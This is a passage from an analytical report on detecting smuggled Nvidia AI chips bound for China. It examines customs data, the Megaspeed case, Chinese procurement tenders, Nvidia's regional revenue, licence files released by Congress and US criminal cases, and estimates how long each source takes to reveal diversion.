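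An importer can also ask American customs to leave its name and its supplier's name out of the manifests it releases. The protection lasts two years and is renewable. The rest of the entry remains, so a product search may still find a shipment that a search for the company's name would miss. This probably matters less for AI chips than false descriptions do, because these manifests cover sea shipments and few AI chips appear in them.

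### Shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China

A search of customs data can find chip shipments when traders name the chips. In *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner used such a search to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, on their way to two Chinese companies.

The Vietnamese shipments came from Etron Vietnam Technologies, which sent consignments of 8 and 16 A100s in July and October 2024 to ELB International in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong like mainland China. The customs data identified both companies. All Eyes on Wagner then used a press article to identify ELB as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai, and a shared website to connect the Vietnamese company to the same group. The allegation that the chips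 were transferred within a Chinese group therefore relies on this corporate research as well as the customs data.

In the Malaysian shipments of February and March 2025, a logistics firm sent goods by air to a company in Chengdu. It described one consignment as an "A100 GPU baseboard" and the other as a "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". The second product does not exist, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and the H100 is a data-centre chip. The investigators suspected an attempt to disguise H100s, but the description still named the H100, and a clerk's mistake is just as possible. The actual supplier remained unknown because the records listed the forwarder instead. The investigators could not find the Chengdu buyer either. They had only its address, in a district with a Huawei computing centre, so their suggestion that the centre might benefit is speculation.

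The larger study came from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth approximately $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It combined Southeast Asian trade data with corporate records, and separately used Chinese government records to trace purchases by universities. It counted only chips that a document or trade record explicitly named, which keeps ordinary servers out of the total but also leaves out restricted chips that smugglers declared as something else.

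The chips included A100s, H100s and products based on the AD102, a processor in some of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some went from Taiwan to Vietnam, supposedly for testing, and some of those continued to Hong Kong. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so testing could explain the first leg, but it does not explain why the chips then went to Hong Kong instead of to a buyer elsewhere.

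Profit New Limited and ELB International dominated the Hong Kong side. Tom's Hardware reports that Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If that sum is part of the $13.4 million, one day accounts for 65 percent of the value C4ADS found in three years. Adding or missing such a large day would then change the total more than dozens of ordinary shipments would. Some of the high-value entries had no weight, freight or insurance figures, and their import values were suspiciously round.

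C4ADS published the study on 9 September 2026, so the delay would be 252 days for a shipment on the last day of 2025 and 1,347 days for one on the first day of 2023. Tom's Hardware gives the period as 2022 to 2025, which would raise the maximum to 1,419 days if the count begins on 21 October 2022, when the chip controls took effect. The big shipment day in March 2025 came about a year and a half (527 to 557 days) before publication.

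| Investigation | Shipments | Published | Shortest delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, Megaspeed's last batch | November 2025 | by 23 December 2025 | 23 days | 52 days |
| All Eyes on Wagner | July 2024 to March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 57 days | 330 days |
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 252 days | 1,347 days |

(The delays use the first and last days of the months or years given, so the real extremes may lie slightly inside them.)

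Publication lag probably explains only a small part of C4ADS's delay. If the records became readable within about two months, as the Malaysian and Indonesian ones did for Bloomberg, another six months to three and a half years passed before someone had searched them, checked the companies and written up the result. Part of the network was also public earlier. All Eyes on Wagner had named ELB 470 days before C4ADS did, and the two sets of shipments may overlap. For a New York Times investigation in August 2024, C4ADS had traced a Vietnamese company that imported servers marked as containing restricted chips and sent similar hardware to Beijing. For shipments already exposed, the time to the 2026 report overstates the recognition lag.

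C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume" of diverted chips, and the sums involved support this. At an assumed average of $10,000 a chip, C4ADS's total of $13.4 million would buy 1,340 chips, about 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025. The 30 servers seized in Kuala Lumpur were worth nine-tenths of C4ADS's total.

The count could also include some legal shipments. Southeast Asian customs records would not normally include an American licence number, so an analyst has to infer that nobody obtained one. That inference is reasonable for A100s and H100s but less safe for products based on the AD102, which the controls did not cover until November 2023. A few such mistakes would matter much less than all the shipments that a search by product name cannot find.

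### Megaspeed by date

Most of Megaspeed's recorded trade is ordinary and openly declared, which makes it much easier to follow. The company began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming group. According to Thairath Online, 7Road sold it to a company in the British Virgin Islands in roughly March 2023, about five months after the first American chip controls. In November 2023 it passed to a Singaporean owner, and four days later it became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. C4ADS still considers Megaspeed's ultimate ownership unresolved, which matters because a Chinese parent would have made its purchases subject to the licence rules of November 2023.

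Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025, it had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times that amount. Cloud companies often borrow to buy chips, so the ratio is not evidence of diversion, but Megaspeed has not explained where the money came from.

The Commerce Department's 2024 inquiry began after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity, according to Business Today. In May 2025, the department requested Nvidia's records of both direct and indirect sales. BIS agents and Singapore police carried out the on-site check in June, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

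By then, Megaspeed had already bought most of its Nvidia processors, in the six weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline of 15 May 2025, according to BitcoinEthereumNews. If "most" means more than half of the $4.6 billion, the company spent over $2.3 billion in that time. Those weeks overlap with April, when Taiwan's statistics show a record $2.74 billion going to Malaysia. The two sums are not directly comparable, because Megaspeed also imported into Indonesia and may have received goods from outside Taiwan. Still, Megaspeed's buying ahead of the deadline could explain a sizeable part of the April surge, for which the trade totals don't identify buyers.

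The American inquiry was thus at least three months old when the main purchases began, and yet they went ahead.

The New York Times followed in October 2025 with *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which found nearly $2 billion of imports in ImportGenius, a trade database. Two months later, Bloomberg reported a total more than twice as high. Differences in the countries, subsidiaries and months covered could explain the gap, and such figures are best treated as minimums. Bloomberg's records also showed the batch of Blackwell chips that arrived in November 2025, five months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The chips may have come from older orders or through other suppliers.

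At that stage the investigation had not established any violation, according to people familiar with it cited by DIGITIMES. Malaysia's trade ministry also saw no clear evidence of one. By November 2026 the Malaysian authorities were investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary over possible diversion, and on 12 November Megaspeed said it was examining its own compliance with export controls (Business Today, *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*).

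The joint statement of 17 November 2026 confirmed the criminal investigation. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List with six other firms from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* says the listed firms include Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that Megaspeed owns, and a unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which called its listing "erroneous". Raj's *Explained* reports that the stated reason was the risk that the firms could help divert advanced computing technology. This is not a finding that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. As of late November 2026, the Justice Department had not announced charges against it.

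| Event | Date | Days after the main purchases (3 April to 15 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | June 2025 | 17 to 88 |
| The New York Times reports on the imports | October 2025 | 139 to 211 |
| Bloomberg's import count is public | by 23 December 2025 | 222 to 264 |
| US departments publish their account | 17 November 2026 | 551 to 593 |
| Megaspeed goes on the Entity List | 23 November 2026 | 557 to 599 |

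The confirmation lag depends heavily on whose suspicion it is counted from. Megaspeed went on the Entity List 388 to 418 days after the New York Times report and 692 to 1,057 days after the Commerce inquiry opened. The second range is wide because the government has disclosed only the year the inquiry began. Disagreement within Washington took up some of that time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, and Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk. Singapore's position may also have slowed the process. Its home affairs ministry says it prosecutes fraud and breaches of its own laws but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

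### 136,000 GPUs imported, 86,000 catalogued

Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 GPUs in the customs records from Megaspeed's founding to November 2025. Nvidia had inspected the company's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes from Bloomberg's report. The difference is

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs,

or 37 percent of the recorded imports.

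The import figure looks plausible, since $4.6 billion divided by 136,000 GPUs is about $33,800 each, within the range of $30,000 to $50,000 used earlier for a GPU and its share of the server. But customs records may list a server or rack as a single item, so an analyst has to work out how many GPUs it holds. Mistaking 100 racks of 72 GPUs for eight-GPU servers would lower the total by 6,400 GPUs. Combining Malaysian and Indonesian records would also count a machine twice if it entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia, unless the analyst removed the duplicate.

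The published figures for Blackwell and older chips cannot all describe the same machines at the same time. Thairath Online says that more than half of the 136,000 imported GPUs were Blackwells, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older chips. According to BitcoinEthereumNews, Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If that means 5,000, then 81,000 of the 86,000 catalogued GPUs were older models, at least 13,000 more than Megaspeed had imported. The two inspection figures may come from different visits, the customs data may have missed some older chips, or "more than half" may refer to value. Until someone publishes the dates and models behind the import and inspection counts, the 50,000 gap between them is a rough figure.

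Even if the gap were known exactly, it could have several explanations. The catalogue would omit chips that arrived after an inspection and chips at sites Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed's public account of its data centres differed from the one Nvidia gave Washington, so the two companies may not have had the same list of sites in mind. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the quantities there matched the shortfall. It is also still possible that chips were diverted to China, which could not lawfully buy many of those that are missing.

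The gap was therefore good grounds for an investigation. It was a stronger lead than national trade totals could provide because it concerned one company with a limited number of buildings. But it doesn't justify adding 50,000 GPUs to estimates of China's stock, because Epoch AI accepts that possibly none of them were diverted.

Nvidia has consistently said that it found no evidence of diversion. It also described Megaspeed as wholly owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said more cautiously that it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again, which leaves open the possibility that some were missing. Nvidia has a commercial interest in finding no diversion, but it has also been inside the buildings, which gave it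 evidence that Bloomberg's customs data could not provide. Its decision in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed could have been a precaution during an official inquiry or a response to suspicions it did not make public.

Megaspeed told Bloomberg that it complied with the laws of every relevant country, including US export controls. The company rents computing power to customers including Alibaba, so Chinese companies could have been lawfully using the 86,000 catalogued GPUs while the chips stayed in Southeast Asia.

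Sellers' export records offer a partial check on the imports. Aivres, a California server maker with a Chinese parent, exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and Megaspeed was among the recipients, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. About $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips. Some of these exports are probably the same goods that Bloomberg counted on arrival, so the two totals cannot be added together. The export records could help establish how many machines Megaspeed received, but like the import records, they don't show where the machines went after reaching Southeast Asia.

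The Information, a technology news site, reported that a network of companies it linked to Megaspeed and Speedmatrix had helped move around 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s into China. Reuters could not verify this. Those chips all predate Blackwell, and Megaspeed's recorded imports included fewer than 68,000 pre-Blackwell GPUs. If the allegation is right, most of the 240,000 came through other importers or through shipments missing from Bloomberg's data.

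Investigators could learn more from serial numbers than from any of these totals. In November 2026 Bloomberg found one in documents that a Shanghai company had filed to obtain a loan. It belonged to a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, at a data centre in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Megaspeed had used renderings of that site in a 2024 presentation to investors. The Shanghai company said it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and called the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted chips there. Racks of this type reached their first customers in July 2025, so this one was almost certainly not among the purchases of April and May. A public warranty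 database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, which declined to say who had bought the rack or when.

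## Tenders, company accounts and export licence data

Public bodies in China publish notices when they buy equipment, and some list the buyer, the seller and the exact model of a restricted chip. The quantities are tiny. C4ADS found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six and a half months of contracts. Nvidia's accounts and American export licences cover far larger quantities, but an outsider can't tell from either where the chips ended up.

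### How Chinese tenders become public

A Chinese university, government office or state laboratory that wants a server usually first issues a call for bids, which describes the equipment in enough detail for suppliers to price it. After choosing a supplier, it publishes a result with the winner's name and often the model, quantity and price. On 9 April 2024, for example, the Guangdong Institute of Intelligent Science and Technology bought ten H100s through a contract with Shenzhen Junzheng Technology, according to Exovera, a research firm.

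The result of a tender is better evidence of a purchase than the call for bids, which shows only that someone wanted the chips. Chinese law requires agencies that buy for state bodies to check that a supplier can deliver before they name it the winner and sign a contract, according to Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*. Delivery normally comes after that, so a researcher who read the results every day could learn of a purchase before the server reached the buyer.

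The notice doesn't show when the chips entered China, though. The supplier may have stored them for years or may not have imported them yet. The A100 is especially ambiguous because exporters could send it to China without a licence until October 2022, so one that a university bought in 2025 may have arrived legally three years earlier. An H200 in a 2025 contract is stronger evidence of diversion, because Nvidia launched that chip after the controls began and no legal old stock existed.

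That inference has become weaker since licensed H200s started arriving in 2026. A university's procurement result of 21 October 2026 listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,600) each, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported it 24 days later. That is more than twice the roughly $27,000 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, which relays Reuters reporting. A reseller evidently took a large markup, but the chips could have come in with or without a licence.

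### What tender reviews have found

Journalists were using these documents soon after the first chip controls. In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that China's nuclear weapons research institute had been buying Intel and Nvidia chips from resellers since 2020, although the United States had blacklisted the institute in 1997. The oldest purchases were two to three years old when the report appeared. ExecutiveGov's *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* (2023) summarises the findings.

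Reuters followed in April 2024 with a review of tenders that suppliers had fulfilled between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that the buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hubei Earthquake Administration, and that the 11 sellers were little-known companies. The contracts were worth about $10,000 to $259,000. BIS's tighter limits took effect only three days before the first of these purchases, so some of the servers may have entered China lawfully before the deadline.

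Searching the notices takes a lot of work. For the New York Times investigation of August 2024, C4ADS went through more than 100,000 procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted chips since October 2022. The notices were already public, so most of the delay in such studies is recognition lag.

Another Reuters review, in December 2025, found that Chinese universities, research laboratories and data-centre operators had H200s before Washington allowed any sales. SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China* cites a Beijing professor who said openly that his laboratory had eight. Buyers have little reason to hide their purchases, because Chinese law doesn't forbid them and good hardware helps universities recruit.

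C4ADS then examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven eight-GPU servers, for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip. Buyers often include the chips in large orders covering many products, which makes them harder to spot, according to C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). In one case the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

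Some of the fact sheet's examples are weaker than others. Shanghai Maritime University had asked for two A800s (an earlier Nvidia chip for the Chinese market) and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but had not yet awarded the contract. If the total of 56 chips includes these twelve, more than a fifth of them may never have reached the buyer. The A100s could also be old stock.

The table below uses July 2026 as the date for C4ADS because the fact sheet came out then, about two months before the full report of 9 September. The table also includes a study of military tenders by John Costello of WireScreen, counted only from 21 October 2022, when the chip controls began.

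| Review | Tenders or contracts from | Published | Days after the last day covered | Days after the first day covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 20 November 2023 to 28 February 2024 | April 2024 | 33 to 62 | 133 to 162 |
| WireScreen | October 2022 to 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 152 | 1,319 |
| C4ADS | 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 | July 2026 | 167 to 197 | 365 to 395 |

All these delays start with the paperwork for the purchase, so the time since the chips crossed the border could be longer.

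Private companies, by far the largest buyers, do not have to announce their purchases in this way. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, planned to spend about $14.3 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by ServerNews. That is more than 8,000 times the value of the 56 chips C4ADS identified.

The Chinese military publishes some tenders. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and found many that named Nvidia products and came directly from official military procurement channels. The Wire China reports that PLA units and academies requested specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of the requests were for the A100 and A800. Some of these requests predate the controls, and a request doesn't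 prove that the chips were delivered.

Other military purchases are harder to find. Costello reports that American chips were often disguised in procurement records as part of "domestic" Chinese servers, and that military buyers used shell companies or rented computing power. Classified projects presumably produce no public notice. Tenders can place a particular chip at a particular institution, sometimes within weeks, but they are a very poor basis for estimating how many chips China has.

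### Nvidia's revenue by region

Nvidia's accounts cover all its sales, whether the buyer is public or private, and come out quickly. Nvidia published its results for the quarter ended 25 October 2026 on 17 November, 23 to 113 days after the sales they cover. The detailed quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called a 10-Q, can take slightly longer. Nvidia filed its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ended 26 July on 26 August, 31 to 121 days after the sales.

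These reports break down revenue by region, which until 2025 meant the place where Nvidia billed the customer. Suppose an American cloud company ordered $100 million of chips for a data centre in Ohio and had its Singapore office pay the invoice. Nvidia would have reported $100 million of revenue from Singapore, although the chips went to Ohio.

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.68 billion to Singapore, according to the financial data site Bullfincher. That was 18 percent of its revenue and more than it billed to China. The share reached 22 percent in the quarter to July 2025, according to Wccftech, which quotes Nvidia as saying that customers use Singapore for "centralized invoicing". Dafinchi's *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, a summary of the company's earnings call, adds that the invoices were mainly for American customers. Wccftech also notes that the total includes gaming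 products and that several graphics card makers operate in Singapore.

In its report for the quarter ended 26 October 2025, Nvidia began sorting revenue by where each customer is headquartered instead. It also recalculated earlier years, so the two methods can be compared for the same sales. The headquarters figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026). The first "other" figure is the total minus Bullfincher's four regions.

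| Region, fiscal year to 26 January 2025 | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.26 billion | $77.48 billion |
| Singapore | $23.68 billion | included in "other" |
| Taiwan | $20.57 billion | $23.60 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.11 billion | $25.05 billion |
| Other | $7.88 billion | $4.37 billion |
| Total | $130.50 billion | $130.50 billion |

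Under the new method, customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China account for $4.37 billion. At least $19.3 billion of the revenue billed to Singapore, or about four-fifths, must therefore have come from American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies. This supports Nvidia's explanation of the invoices, although both sets of figures come from Nvidia.

China's total rises by $7.94 billion, or 46 percent. Chinese companies evidently paid for many of their purchases through offices elsewhere. They could buy H20s without a licence throughout that year, and gaming cards make up part of the total, so the increase isn't evidence of smuggling either. A smuggler's front company in Malaysia would not count as Chinese under either method unless Nvidia knew who was behind it.

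The new method also hides part of the trade that matters most for diversion, because it assigns revenue from chips sold to a server maker to the place where the maker has its headquarters. If Gigabyte bought the chips for the rack that turned up in Shanghai directly from Nvidia, Nvidia would have counted them as Taiwanese revenue. Nvidia's revenue from customers with headquarters in "other" places was only $4.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, yet Taiwan shipped $6.45 billion of equipment to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025. Most of the chips going to Southeast Asia must therefore be in Nvidia's figures for other places.

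A footnote in the accounts narrows this down a little. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in that year was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. Revenue from Taiwanese customers came to $42.3 billion, so at most

$42.3 billion × 0.24 ≈ $10.2 billion

went to data-centre customers based anywhere else. Any chips that smugglers obtained openly through Taiwanese server makers should be in that remainder, but so should those of every legitimate buyer in Japan, India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. A smuggler who posed as an American customer would be in the 76 percent. And an American customer may put its servers in Malaysia, so even a perfect list of end customers would not give the chips' location.

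Nvidia's comments on China are more useful when they concern licensed products. By late October 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the licences granted that summer, according to Game Industry Library (2025). A year later, it reported $2.4 billion in quarterly sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100, H200 and H20). Legal sales had restarted in earnest, and the accounts revealed this at most four months later.

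### Licence files released by Congress

Legal sales of restricted chips also leave a record before shipment, because the exporter must submit an application to BIS stating the product, quantity and buyer. BIS doesn't publish these applications, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give them to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committee on request, as the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks explains. The committee may then publish them if it decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national interest, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

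The delay therefore depends on when politicians ask for the files and choose to release them. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023, complained that BIS officials "never report to the public on export licenses" and called for a reporting requirement. He released licence data in October 2021 (Bloomberg, *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*) and again in March 2023 (Reuters, *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2023). Both sets of data concerned blacklisted Chinese companies and many kinds of goods, not AI chips in particular.

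| Licences approved | Released | Delay for the last approvals | Delay for the first approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to April 2021 | October 2021 | 5 to 6 months | 11 to 12 months |
| January to March 2022 | March 2023 | 11 to 12 months | 14 to 15 months |
| December 2025 to 11 May 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 6 months | up to 12 months |

The most recent release matters most for AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), called it the most detailed disclosure in the history of the act. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26 percent, in 21 applications. The records run to 11 May 2026, 192 days before the release. An approval on 1 December 2025 would have gone undisclosed for 353 days. If BIS approved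 nothing until its new rule took effect on 15 January, the longest delay was 308 days.

Some of this had leaked earlier. By May, Reuters had reported that roughly ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The files added names and quantities. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, while the other three got all the chips they requested. The Pentagon now lists all four as Chinese military companies, but only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales.

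The chips were Nvidia's H200 and the comparable MI325X from its American rival AMD. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that several buyers had approvals for both. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips, for instance, were split about evenly between Nvidia chips for the parent company and AMD chips for a subsidiary.

Licence files may hold leads on smuggling, though they cannot reveal it directly because smugglers don't apply for licences. The committee alleges that Nvidia asked to sell through companies that may have been fronts for chip smuggling, and Mast called two of them "fake companies". Freedom Bunker reports that New York Times journalists found empty offices at both companies' addresses. It is unclear whether BIS approved any sale through them.

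The files also leave out chips too weak to need a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to an October 2026 Reuters report cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is more than three times the number of chips in the approved licences, although each card is less powerful.

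### From approval to delivery

An approval only gives the exporter permission to ship. BIS warned in 2021 that licences alone were not enough to draw conclusions about exports to the companies concerned. In 2023 it added that licences are generally valid for four years and that exporters leave a substantial number partly unused. The orders Mathur describes appear in the newly released records as approved but "not shipped".

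Deliveries started slowly. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to send the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By May nobody had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia's licensed sales to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July and about 2.2 percent in the next. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, without giving a reason.

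China's own limits held up many of the chips. The Information reported in July that Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000 H200s in total and wanted companies to use them for training models, while relying on Chinese processors to run the models. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The stockpile figure came from two unnamed people and the delivery figure from one.

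| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies ask BIS for permission | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approves | 879,868 | by 11 May 2026 |
| H200s wait in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Beijing may admit | fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Nvidia sells to China in one quarter | about 89,000 | 27 July to 25 October 2026 |
| Large internet companies receive | about 10,000 each | the months before November 2026 |

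The 89,000 is an estimate based on a price of $27,000 per H200:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 88,900 chips.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, not only the H200. The true number therefore depends on which of these products Nvidia sold.

The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, they would cost $16.2 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the two quarters to 25 October came to less than $3.5 billion. Nvidia may still own most of the chips and have sent them to Hong Kong as inventory. Server makers from other countries may have bought them, in which case Nvidia would not count the sales as Chinese. Or the figure may be wrong. That many chips would also use up nearly all the licences available to Nvidia, because about 225,000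 of the approved chips were AMD's, which leaves at most 655,000 for Nvidia as of May.

This can be checked against trade statistics. Licensed H200s have to be shipped from the United States, and $16.2 billion is almost a fifth of Hong Kong's total imports in July 2026. A stockpile of that size should be visible in both US export and Hong Kong import figures, even if the chips arrived over several months.

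Under American rules, the chips in Hong Kong have already been exported to China, but a company in Beijing cannot use them until they cross into the mainland. How to count them therefore depends on whether the question is about exports or usable chips. Adding all 879,868 approved chips to China's stock, at one H100e each, would add more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. The deliveries that Reuters' sources describe would justify adding only tens of thousands of chips.

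### Chips sold minus chips with known owners

Company accounts can also support a calculation for the whole world. An analyst estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, subtracts those with a known owner and looks at what is left. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on how to enforce international AI agreements, take such figures from Epoch AI. Out of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them:

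20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million chips.

Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the second group as a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones, and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Universities, hospitals, banks, government laboratories and small cloud companies buy AI chips legally, and nobody publishes a complete list of these buyers, so the 4.5 million is not a count of smuggled chips. Chips in warehouses or in transit may also have no identifiable owner for months. Even the chips attributed to China are not all smuggled, because Chinese companies bought large numbers of H20s when these needed no licence.

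Small errors in the large totals also matter a great deal. If the number of chips sold and the number traced could each be wrong by 5 percent, the remainder could be anywhere from 2.7 million to 6.3 million. A 5 percent error in worldwide sales alone is about a million chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the whole smuggled stock is 660,000 H100e, which could easily fit within that error, although the units differ.

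The remainder is not an upper limit either, because if a genuine cloud company re-exports some of its servers, as in the route that CNAS modelled, the calculation still credits all of them to that company. An on-site count requires an address, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the world's total. Most chips with a known owner therefore still had no known address.

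## Criminal cases and other enforcement

Court cases contain much of the detail missing from company accounts and licence files, because prosecutors can seize phones and demand bank records and emails. They can use this evidence to trace particular servers from an American supplier to a buyer in China. But these details take a long time to become public. In six American cases brought since August 2025, charges came 14 to 45 months after the alleged scheme began, with a median of about 31 months.

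The six US cases below are probably all the chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six such investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The cases below have 16 individual defendants, and the seventeenth would be Hao Global, a company that pleaded guilty along with its owner. The last row is a Taiwanese case.

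| Case | First alleged act | First dated export | Earliest known official action | Public charge | Months from first act to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | December 2024 | Office search, the week before the charge | 5 August 2025 | 34 |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 | No exact date | Not known | 1 October 2026 | 33 to 45 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | May 2023 | None completed | Not known | 25 March 2026 | 34 |
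| Janford Realtor | September 2023 | October 2024 to January 2025 | Two later exports stopped, no date given | 19 November 2025 | 26 |
| Super Micro associates | About October 2023 | Late April 2025 | Inspection, December 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 29 |
| Hao Global | October 2024 | 25 November 2024 | Shipment stopped, 24 February 2025 | 8 December 2025 | 14 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Not known | Not known | Seizure, May 2026 | 24 August 2026 | Not known |

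### Choosing the start date

The delays in the last column would be very different if they were counted from the first dated export: seven or eight months for ALX, 10 to 13 for Janford, about 11 for Super Micro and just over 12 for Hao Global. Neither starting point is ideal for estimating China's stock of chips.

Measuring detection time from the first alleged act can overstate the delay. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people conspired from September 2023 to send GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never sold any property, as a front. The first exports in the indictment, totaling 400 A100s, took place between October 2024 and January 2025, so there was no known export to detect for at least the first year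 of the alleged conspiracy.

Measuring the delay from the first dated export can understate it, because prosecutors describe the shipments they can prove best and may leave out earlier ones. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes a December 2024 shipment by ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, but adds that ALX had already made at least 20 similar ones. Prosecutors allege that its illegal exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. If ALX spread them evenly over that period, the chips left the country an average of about a year and a half before the arrests.

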